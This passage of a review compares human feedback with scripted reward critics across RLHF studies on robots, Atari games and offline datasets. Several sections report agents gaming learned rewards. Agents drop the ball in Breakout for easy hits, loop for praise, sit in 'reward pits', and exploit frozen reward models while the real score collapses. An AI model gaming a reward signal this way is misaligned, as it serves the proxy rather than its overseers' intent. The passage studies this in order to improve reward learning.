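One of the researchers also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The researcher knew how the method worked, so this is weak evidence about how well it would work for ordinary users.

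With TAMER, praise could make the same robot unlearn a behavior. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicted 4 points for staying and 3 for driving. If a reward of 1 moves the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, it drops to 2.5, which is lower than the prediction for driving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

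### Where COACH can fail

COACH also fails with some kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that it ignores the discount. In the paper's example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, so the agent should go right. If the teacher gives each step's reward as feedback, COACH acts as if left were worth 14 and goes left. The paper also finds this problem when the teacher marks whether each action matches a target policy, but not when the teacher gives advantage feedback.

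Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback on step t of a game by γ^t and keeps a trace of all the actions so far that doesn't fade. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback if the teacher is consistent. As with COACH, learning can stop at a local optimum, so the resulting policy may not be the best possible.

The proof for marks on correct actions assumes that an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 point on every step forever. In the corridor, the points stop when the agent leaves. With 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, leaving from the last square earns 1, but pacing back and forth from there is worth 4.7 at γ = 0.9. So the agent again does better by looping, even though nobody praises a wrong move. This may explain why Q-learning failed with the action feedback in the earlier study, where reaching the goal ended the game, while Shah and colleagues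 conclude that it will learn the target policy from such marks.

### Learning what a teacher's silence means

COACH does not change the agent's behaviour when the teacher is silent. But with some teachers, silence after a move does mean something, and what it means depends on their habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two learning algorithms to account for this by treating feedback as communication that depends on both the behaviour a person wants and how that person teaches.

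Suppose a teacher praises 20% of good moves and criticises 90% of bad ones. This teacher is silent after 80% of good moves but only 10% of bad ones, so silence makes the odds that a move was good 8 times higher. A learner that thought good and bad equally likely should now be 89% confident that the move was good. If the teacher instead praises 90% of good moves and criticises 20% of bad ones, the same learner should be only 11% confident after silence. If the teacher comments equally often on good and bad moves, silence shouldn't change the learner's confidence.

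The learner doesn't have to know these habits in advance, because it can estimate how often a teacher gives praise and criticism, as in SABL, a method from Loftin and colleagues. If other labels have already shown that a move is right, and the teacher usually says nothing about it, the learner can infer that this teacher's silence is a good sign. The Pac-Man learner instead used one rule for all 26 volunteers.

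SABL assumes that the way a teacher gives feedback doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that Advise assumes the same. A teacher who praises a move at first but gives no feedback once the agent has mastered it would violate this assumption.

### How the algorithm can decide which teacher wins

The 2015 Pac-Man study used Advise, which treats labels roughly as people seem to mean them. We therefore can't infer from its result how the same volunteers would have compared with the simulated teacher if the agent had added their labels to its reward. A critic might also beat people just because its programmer knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed.

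Ho and colleagues tested their six learning programs with two simulated teachers, each of which taught every program the same way. The first gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, and punished the dog for walking backwards or entering the garden. It taught all six programs successfully. The second also rewarded each correct step along the way, and it worked well mainly with the two programs that treated feedback as evidence. It never mislabelled a move, yet it had much the same trouble as the human volunteers with the programs that maximised reward. Removing every accidental error from the volunteers' feedback would therefore not have eliminated the loops.

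## People against a perfect judge of reward in simulated robots and Atari games

The programs that got stuck in praise loops treated each piece of feedback as a reward. In their 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips, and the agent learned from the model's rewards. The model could rate behaviour nobody had watched, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

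The researchers also ran the same training with the people replaced by a reward critic, whose feedback is based strictly on the task's true reward. The comparison covered eight simulated robots and seven Atari games.

### Learning the reward and the behaviour together

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward.
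2. The software sent pairs of recent clips to a person, who chose the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell.
3. The reward model was a set of three networks, and the software kept refitting them to the comparisons. It also used them to choose new pairs, favouring those on which the networks disagreed most.

The networks used the Bradley–Terry formula, allowing for 10% of answers to be random. When the researchers collected all the critic's labels at the start instead of throughout training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but not how to score, so the same rally went on forever.

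Most of the human teachers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about each task and played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. A comparison usually took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours. The instructions they received for the robot tasks included the sentence "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

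### A robot that had to stay upright

On the robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from the critic. On most tasks, the human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 of the critic's.

With 1,400 labels from the critic, agents did slightly better than those given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned positive reward to any behaviour usually followed by high reward, which made the task easier to learn. If so, a learned reward can be better shaped than the true one even without human input.

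People clearly beat the critic on one robot, the four-legged Ant. The researchers had told them to prefer whichever Ant was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both or neither were. The task's true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the critic judged by total reward, so speed could outweigh the bonus. Suppose the bonus is worth 1 point, an upright Ant earns 2 more for its speed, and an Ant sliding along on its back earns 4. The critic ranks the second Ant higher, by 4 points to 3, while a person following the instructions prefers the first.

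The extra information therefore came from the researchers, who had decided that posture mattered more than speed. A program that applied the same rule might have taught the Ant as well or better, but Christiano and colleagues didn't test one. For two of the other robots, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short, so those results are weak evidence about untrained teachers.

### Passing cars in Enduro

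In the Atari games, people gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games they taught the agent about as well as the critic or slightly worse, and their 5,500 labels often worked about as well as 3,300 from the critic. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because people made mistakes, because contractors working on the same game disagreed, or because their working hours were uneven, which could concentrate the labels on a few kinds of situation. In Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the agent with human teachers never got past the first level. The researchers think this was because the short clips were too confusing to judge.

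People did much better than the critic in the driving game Enduro. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes another car, so it has little chance to discover that passing is worthwhile. A3C, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, struggled whether it was trained on the true score or on the critic's labels. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the true score.

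Each human result came from a single training run, while the critic's results were averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. If people and the critic were equally good teachers, a human run would beat all three of the critic's runs on a game a quarter of the time, and all five on a robot task a sixth of the time. By luck alone, we would expect this on about three of the fifteen tasks. Luck is a poor explanation for the human run's win on Enduro, though, because the critic's agents scored about zero.

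*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later showed how much the Enduro result depended on the learning algorithm. It used a neural-network version of Q-learning instead of A3C. The table shows approximate scores when a reward critic supplied the labels.

| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels | Q-learning, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
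| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

With Q-learning, the critic's labels were enough to learn Enduro. The extra labels don't explain this, since 3,400 labels were enough for a score of 1,400. People had helped A3C with a problem that Q-learning could solve without them. In other games, such as Beamrider, the critic's labels worked much better with A3C than with Q-learning.

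### Judging where a clip is heading

The critic counted only the reward earned within a clip. People who see one car catching up with another can tell what is about to happen and may take it into account.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall and loses some points. The first clip has the higher reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

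Their model assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. For one action,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where Q*(s, a) is the action's Q-value, as in the first section, and V*(s) is the highest Q-value in that state. A clip's regret is the sum over its actions. It takes the place of reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign reversed because people prefer less regret.

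If the task involves no chance, a clip's regret also equals the value of its first state minus both the reward earned during the clip and the value of its last state. A clip that ends in a bad state therefore has high regret even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

In the small grid, a step up from the starting square and a bump into the edge both earn −1, but regret breaks this tie too. The starting square is worth 6 points and the square above it is worth 7. The step up has a regret of 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0, and the bump has a regret of 6 − (−1 + 6) = 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the step. A step to the right also has zero regret, so a strict critic based on regret would rate the two good moves equally, as an all-policy critic does.

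When chance does matter, regret in this model depends on the decision rather than its outcome. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, buying it has positive regret even when the ticket wins.

### Do people judge this way?

Knox and colleagues tested the model with a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van before they compared clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

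The regret model gave the answers people chose an average probability of about 57% (a geometric mean, calculated from the published losses), compared with 54% for a model based only on reward and 50% for guessing. This improvement is modest, but there was more direct evidence in pairs with the same difference in reward, where people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more.

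With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the reward-only model, but with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected extra pairs of clips specifically to improve the reward-only model's results, and without those pairs its policies were worse than moving at random.

Comparisons based only on reward can also leave out information the agent needs. If every move in the small grid earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the scores of two clips of the same length would rise by the same amount, so a reward critic would give the same answers as before. But the agent should now wander forever instead of going to the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons are always enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies.

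Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending would have been a hint about the task that didn't come from the feedback. An attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, but in their version the robot received a penalty and carried on.

The contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip, which might have stopped them from looking ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much such wording matters in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question moved answers only slightly towards the reward-only model. Teaching people to add up the points had a larger effect. The contractors may therefore have looked ahead despite their instructions, although nobody has tested that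 exact instruction.

The regret model also assumes that people know what the best actions are. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the board reappears on the right, so they prefer a move to the left. A learner that trusts the person's knowledge would conclude that something valuable is on the left. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people instead judge a clip by adding its reward to the future reward they expect, correctly or not. A learner can then estimate the person's goals and expectations separately.

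*SP3O* (2026) proposes the less demanding assumption that people can foresee what the agent they are watching will do next. They wouldn't need to know what a perfect agent would do.

### How looking ahead can speed up learning

Both Atari studies trained their reward models as if people judged a clip only by the reward in it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually judge by regret, such a model learns the negative of regret, called the optimal advantage. The agent then maximises this as if it were the task's reward.

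In the small grid, the best move from any square would earn 0, a bump would earn −1 and a step back would earn −2. An agent with these rewards doesn't have to plan ahead, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. The optimal policies also stay the same. The shaping theorem in the previous section gives these rewards when each state's potential is its true value.

Knox and colleagues checked this with simulated teachers on 100 small grids. Q-learning was faster with a reward model fitted to 100,000 regret-based preferences than with the true reward. It was faster still with the exact optimal advantage.

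People could teach better than a reward critic this way, but noise would not be the reason. They would be judging something more useful than reward, and a flawless critic based on regret would presumably teach better than either people or the reward critic.

The advantage depends on how accurate the reward model is. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every reward should be a little higher or lower. If the model in the small grid adds 1.5 to each reward, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. The agent gains a point each time it steps forward and back, so it never finishes.

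In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that maximised the total of these learned rewards with one that took the action rated highest in each state. The two agents' results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop's total reward was positive or negative and whether the agent was supposed to finish the task. One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, which brings the rewards closer to the right level.

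### Nine Atari games and one human win

Ibarz and colleagues had expected human feedback to work well in games that require a lot of exploration, because people could reward promising attempts. Their agents first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved by learning from comparisons. Contractors labelled clips from nine games, providing up to 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of work.

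People did better than the reward critic only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and no longer in Enduro. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about the same in most other games. Ibarz and colleagues think that people's labels shaped the reward helpfully in Beamrider, but each human result again came from a single run, compared with three for the critic.

The critic also had the advantage of labelling new clips more often, after every 100,000 steps of training. People labelled them about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. For much of the training, the agent with human teachers therefore used a reward model fitted to its older behaviour.

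### Pressing the wrong key

To find out whether mistakes explained the poor human results, Ibarz and colleagues replaced some of the critic's answers with wrong ones, at several error rates. The contractors had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons, and error rates in this range had little effect on most games. The reward model could tolerate some mistakes because it was designed to allow for random answers.

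The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where this many errors did considerable harm. The game awards points so rarely that most pairs of clips contain none. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 pairs contain points, and that a person answers 10% of all pairs wrongly, which for a pair without points means preferring one clip when the two are equal. The labels would then include 18 correct preferences and 98 accidental ones. The accidental preferences would not consistently favor any behavior, but the reward model would have little else to learn from.

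In Breakout and Pong, random mistakes probably weren't the main problem. The agents had learned to pursue a goal that differed from the game's.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

In both games, the people giving feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy one to hit when the game restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished the agent for dying, although the game takes no points off for it, and the agent became passive.

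The instructions may have contributed to this. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that good play in Breakout meant hitting the ball with the paddle, breaking the blocks and not letting the ball fall. Ibarz and colleagues told theirs to judge only what they could see in the clip. A clip lasts less than two seconds, which is often long enough to show a hit but not its result.

A difference between what people reward and what the game scores doesn't always matter. In Qbert, people didn't distinguish between colouring one block and colouring two in a short clip, but the reward model agreed well with the game's score over longer periods. People overlooked small differences in Qbert, whereas in Breakout they rewarded something the agent could get more of by playing badly.

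People tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere in particular. But this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the same pointless behaviour to collect the predicted reward.

This seems to contradict the result that regret-based labels leave the optimal policies unchanged, but regret gives credit for getting closer to a goal, while a reward model may learn to give credit for already being close. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how much harm credit for being close can do.

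They use an example with three states. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal but loses 1 point for passing through a doorway on the way. After reaching the goal, it returns to a waiting area and needs 100 steps on average to get back to the doorway. An agent that keeps going for the goal earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 5 points for being in the doorway, because people liked clips that ended there. Standing in the doorway then appears to earn 5 points per step, and going for the goal only about 1.03. The agent stays in the doorway and actually loses a point on every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of this kind is enough to cause this if the goal is valuable and hard to revisit.

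They also showed that standard reward learning can produce the confusion when people take the expected future into account. In their proof, the reward model's only input is the state, so it can't reward a particular action. Similarly, the Atari reward models received the last four frames of the game but not the buttons the agent pressed.

Marklund and colleagues cite agents from the 2018 study as examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, one agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In the detective game Private Eye, another agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

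Agents could also exploit reward models trained on the critic's labels. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the new agent found ways to raise the predicted reward while its real score collapsed. The exploitation persisted only when labelling had stopped. If labelling continues, the teacher can mark the behaviour as bad once it appears in the clips. But a person who likes to see the ball hit may keep approving an agent that drops it to get an easier one.

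## Crowd workers against scripted teachers when the agent cannot explore

In the Atari and robot experiments, a teacher's answers changed what the agent tried next, and therefore which clips the teacher saw later. Offline learning removes this loop because the agent never acts during training. It learns only from a fixed set of recordings made earlier by other agents or people. No teacher can affect its exploration, so if human labels still train a better agent than a reward critic's labels do, the advantage must come from the labels themselves.

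The teacher first compares some clips from the recordings. The researchers fit a reward model to these comparisons and use it to assign a reward to every recorded step. A learning algorithm then searches for the best policy that the recordings support.

This policy can be better than any single recording. Suppose one recording in the small grid goes up twice and then turns back, while another wanders to the top left corner and then goes right twice to the goal. An offline agent can join the two good halves into a four-move route that nobody recorded.

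An offline agent can't check its guesses by acting, so if it overestimates an action that is missing from the recordings, no bad result will correct it. Offline algorithms therefore assume that unfamiliar actions are bad, or keep the agent close to recorded behaviour. Errors in the reward model can still mislead the agent. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model rates one step at 3 points instead of 2. A combination of two recordings then looks better than the best real recording, and the agent chooses it. An agent that learned by acting would show this behaviour to the teacher, who could mark it down.

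### About 100 workers and a filter

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, compared crowd workers with scripted teachers, the field's usual name for reward critics. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers read a description of each task and saw five example judgments with the researchers' explanations, then compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each Atari game and each set of walking-robot recordings.

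The researchers also judged a small number of clips themselves and discarded crowd labels that matched these answers too rarely. They tested this procedure on a left-turn driving task, in which five crowd workers each labelled 100 clips under three conditions. Agreement with the researchers rose when the workers saw the examples, and rose again to 98% with the filter.

The filter removed much of the judgment that differed from the researchers' own, so these labels don't show how noisy unfiltered human feedback is. The 98% also doesn't measure agreement with the scripted teacher. That teacher applies a different standard, so a worker could match the researchers almost perfectly and still often contradict it.

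### Five games and three driving tasks

The table shows the Atari scores, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

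The crowd's labels did better in all five games, but their leads in Boxing, Enduro and Pong were much smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps were large only in Breakout and Qbert. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap in Breakout, but it could explain the one in Qbert, because there were only three scripted runs and their results varied widely.

In Enduro, people clearly beat the critic in 2017 by rewarding progress towards passing a car. An offline agent doesn't have to discover passing if the recordings already contain it, and people's lead almost disappears in the offline setting. This fits the idea that people had mainly helped the agent explore.

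In the 2018 study, by contrast, the agent learned Breakout less well from people than from the critic, because it learned to drop the ball to get an easy one to hit. An offline agent can't develop this kind of trick by trial and error, which may be why the same kind of human judgment did less harm offline.

In the driving tasks, the researchers measured how often the car succeeded. The scripted teacher judged clips by a reward formula that combined eight factors, including penalties.

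| Task | Reward formula | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Cut-in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The standard deviations for the scripted and crowd labels were between 0.01 and 0.03, so the crowd's lead on the left turn is large and its deficit on the cut-in is negligible. Yuan and colleagues report that the agents trained on human feedback also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

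### Simulated robots

The robot tasks involved walking, navigating mazes, and using a robotic hand. Yuan and colleagues trained agents with three standard offline algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, and two kinds of reward model. One was a simple model that rates each step on its own, and the other was a transformer, a neural network that can also use earlier steps in the clip.

Scores run from 0 for random moves to 100 for an expert. The table shows the crowd's average minus the scripted teacher's, so a positive number means the crowd's labels produced better agents.

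| Algorithm | Reward model | Walking | Mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | −0.4 | −3.0 | −4.1 |
| IQL | Transformer | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| CQL | Simple | −0.8 | +7.8 | −2.2 |
| CQL | Transformer | +3.6 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | −22.9 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | +8.4 | +3.8 | +0.2 |

The scripted teacher leads in 11 of the 18 comparisons, including all six with IQL. The crowd leads in six of the nine comparisons with the transformer, but in only one of the nine with the simple model. With the best combination of algorithm and reward model for each kind of label, the scripted teacher is slightly ahead in all three kinds of task: 74.8 to 73.3 in walking, 58.9 to 56.1 in the mazes and 55.4 to 54.1 with the hand.

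We can learn little about the labels from the largest gap in the table. With the crowd's labels, TD3BC scored 26 using the simple model and 84 using the transformer on one set of recordings of Walker, a two-legged robot. IQL showed the opposite pattern on a set from Hopper, a one-legged robot, scoring 87 with the simple model and 23 with the transformer.

Tu and colleagues later found the transformer less stable on these crowd labels. They suggested this was because it had learned from 200-step clips but had to rate recordings of up to 1,000 steps. When they cut a long recording into pieces, the transformer's rewards followed a 200-step cycle and barely changed when the robot jumped, landed or fell. With the simple model and a new learning algorithm, they raised the walking average from 73.3 to 82.9. Under IQL, replacing the crowd with a flawless critic had changed that average by less than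 a point.

Some of these recordings are also a weak test of the labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) gave offline agents rewards that were all zero, random, or the reverse of the true ones, and many agents still did well. Recordings often stop when a robot falls, and a pessimistic agent avoids situations where the recordings end, so it can learn to stay upright without being rewarded for it.

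*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar check on Walker recordings that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. IQL scored 110 with the true reward and 101 with no reward. In the Uni-RLHF experiments, IQL scored about 109 on recordings of this kind with either teacher's labels. But reversed rewards lowered the score to 21, so a consistently wrong teacher could still do harm there.

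### Are scripted labels short-sighted?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that crowd workers sometimes did better because scripted labels are short-sighted, while people can judge a clip in its wider context, including what it is leading to.

The experiments didn't test this directly, but their results allow a rough check. An agent trained on the true reward can plan beyond the end of a clip. If short clips hide something important from the scripted teacher, agents trained on its labels should do worse than agents trained on the true reward.

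In Breakout, the scripted labels did much worse than the reward formula, with 3 points against 80, and the crowd's labels made up part of the difference. Cruising shows the same pattern with smaller differences. On the left turn, however, the reward formula and the scripted labels scored nearly the same (0.53 and 0.52), so short-sightedness can't explain why the crowd's labels reached 0.70. The formula was probably a poor guide to completing the turn, and people probably judged by something better.

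The maze results don't fit the explanation well either. The robot earns a reward only at the goal, so a teacher that can't look ahead should have the most trouble in mazes. But with IQL, agents trained on scripted labels did as well as those trained on the true reward, and slightly better than those trained on crowd labels. A scripted teacher that also counted the value of each clip's final position would be a cleaner test of the explanation.

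### Falls, flips and different standards

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) found high rates of disagreement between people and scripted teachers in every group of tasks. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher prefers the clip in which a four-legged robot ends up closer to the goal but on its back, while the person prefers the one in which the robot is still on its feet. In another pair, the scripted teacher does not account for the fact that a walking robot is falling.

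The instructions were to mark down such clips even if the robot had travelled further. Part of the extra information therefore came from the researchers, as with the Ant in 2017. In this case, Kim and colleagues also labelled the clips themselves to avoid the noise of crowd work.

*Residual Reward Models* describes a similar disagreement in a 2025 study with five volunteers. It reports that, in pairs like the one it illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with less reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though they could see each clip's total reward on the screen.

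In the study by Kim and colleagues, scripted labels usually trained better agents than human labels did, even though people can notice a fall that the script misses. The table shows average scores over eight runs per task, with the scripted teacher's score first and the human teachers' second.

| Reward model | Mazes | Walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.3 / 20.2 | 79.6 / 62.4 | 77.3 / 72.8 |
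| With memory | 39.0 / 24.3 | 85.6 / 71.0 | 73.4 / 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0 / 49.4 | 80.1 / 83.7 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

Crowd workers beat the scripted teacher in only one of the nine averages. Without one set of Hopper recordings, the scripted teacher would lead there too. On that set, the crowd workers scored 69 and the scripted teacher 39, with standard deviations of about 30 points.

The scripted teacher had a built-in advantage because its labels came from the same reward used to score walking. A person who marks down an ugly but fast gait is teaching a slightly different task from the one being scored.

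The reward model also mattered. The simple model adds up separate ratings for each step, exactly as a scripted teacher does when judging a clip. A person may care mostly about one moment, such as the robot flipping over. Preference Transformer gives each moment its own weight and takes the preceding steps into account. With the simple model, human feedback trailed scripted feedback by 17 points in walking and 6 points in the mazes. With Preference Transformer, it led slightly in walking and trailed by less than 1 point in the mazes. In the Uni-RLHF results, the crowd also did relatively better with a similar transformer.

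Which kind of teacher works better can also depend on the learning algorithm. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared human and scripted labels using three methods. Two of the methods performed similarly with either kind of label, but the third, Preference Transformer with CQL, did much worse with scripted labels. In Uni-RLHF, CQL with a transformer also did better with crowd labels in all three groups of robot tasks.

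### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence suggests that people teach almost as well as the scripted teacher. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method that needs only ten comparisons. It measures how similar clips are with a network trained on videos of everyday human activity, then uses these similarities to extend the ten answers to thousands of other pairs. In the main tests, its agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, so a weak learner is less likely to have hidden a difference between the teachers.

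Across seven sets of recordings, with five runs each, the agent's average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference came from one set of Walker recordings, where the agent scored 108 with scripted labels and 91 with human labels. On the other six sets, the averages were 73.7 with scripted labels and 72.9 with human labels.

Kim and colleagues, who were specialists, labeled the walking-robot tasks themselves. For four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, they recruited four people with no background in robotics. With only ten comparisons per task, agents trained on these people's labels did about as well as agents trained on the script's flawless ones, averaging 67.2 against 67.6.

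People may have had an advantage on an eighth set, from Hopper, which was not among the seven. The researchers used human labels for it because scripted labels, even in large numbers, had failed with every method they tried. Ten human labels led to a score of 91, compared with 88 for the true reward. However, Kim and colleagues had scored 94 with scripted labels on the same type of recordings, and 85 with human ones, so the failure doesn't show that a reward critic can't teach this task.

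The small gap between human and simulated ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also came from a fixed set of clips.

A trained model can also match a reward critic. In *VLP* (2025), a model trained on video and language judged how well clips of a robot arm followed a written instruction. With 100 labels per task, agents trained on its judgments did about as well as agents trained on scripted labels, and sometimes better. When people teach better than a script, it may be because they judge whether the robot is doing the task, which a program can also learn to do.

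### Which mistakes cost the most

Human and scripted teachers differ in so many ways that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) isolated it by using simulated teachers that were perfect except for one controlled flaw. Its agents learned by acting, so a bad label could also affect what they explored.

The flawless teacher always preferred the clip with more reward. The others differed from it as follows:

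- *Mistake* reversed 10% of its answers at random.
- *Stochastic* chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it erred mostly on close calls.
- *Myopic* gave more weight to the end of a clip. A step 20 steps before the end counted for only 12% as much as the last one.
- *Skip* refused to answer when both clips earned very little.
- *Equal* called a tie when the rewards were close.

The last two used a threshold of 10% of what the agent currently earned in an average clip, so it rose as the agent improved. If that average was 20 points, Equal called a tie whenever two clips were less than 2 points apart, and Skip gave no answer if both earned less than 2.

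Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Wrong answers harmed learning the most. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the flawless, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers.

The harm from Stochastic may come from the number of close calls. A mistake on a close call should matter little, but an agent that has barely begun to learn produces many close calls. If two clips earn 1 and 1.5 points, the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 62% chance of the right answer, so much of the early feedback can be close to random.

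The 10% error rate also did more harm here than similar rates did in most Atari games in a 2018 study, perhaps because that study's reward model allowed for random answers. But when Lee and colleagues added the same kind of allowance in one walking task, it hardly helped.

On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, agents learned better from Skip and Equal than from the flawless teacher. That teacher had to pick a winner even between clips that earned 20.0 and 20.1 points, and it gave the same answer as it would for 20 and 5. The reward model then had to fit a preference between two clips that were almost equally good. A tie instead trained it to value the two clips about the same.

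Questions that ended in ties could be useful too. The Equal teacher declared more ties when the software chose the pairs its reward model was least sure about than when it chose pairs at random, yet the agents learned better with the uncertain pairs.

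## When a teacher's mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

A flawless reward critic reports only which of two clips is better. A teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better clip 52% of the time when it earned 0.1 points more, and almost always when it earned 15 more. This teacher makes more mistakes, but their frequency shows how close the two clips are in reward.

A learner can run the formula backwards. If the teacher prefers A to B with probability p, then

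gap in reward = ln(p / (1 − p))

A preference of 73% means a gap of 1, and 88% means a gap of 2.

### Why the size of a gap matters

Suppose an agent can take a safe route that always ends at B, or a gamble that ends at A half the time and at C the other half. A flawless critic reports that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should gamble. If a teacher whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, A is worth 1 point more than B, and C is worth 2 points less than B. The gamble is then half a point worse than the safe route on average. With the two percentages swapped, it would be half a point better.

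Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out a teacher's mistakes being more useful than a critic's perfect choices, because the critic's labels don't include the differences in total reward between clips, which the learner would need to imitate the teacher's errors. A critic that reported each clip's total reward would be at least as useful as the teacher, because the learner could calculate those differences and simulate the errors.

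In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions a learner couldn't tell apart even after unlimited feedback of various kinds. With Bradley–Terry comparisons between clips of any length, the learner can recover the exact reward of every possible move, provided it knows how noisy the teacher is. For example, if the teacher repeatedly compares a single move with an empty clip that earns nothing, the learner can calculate the move's reward from how often the teacher prefers it. If the teacher compares only complete games, the only remaining ambiguity is the harmless kind that comes from adding differences in potential.

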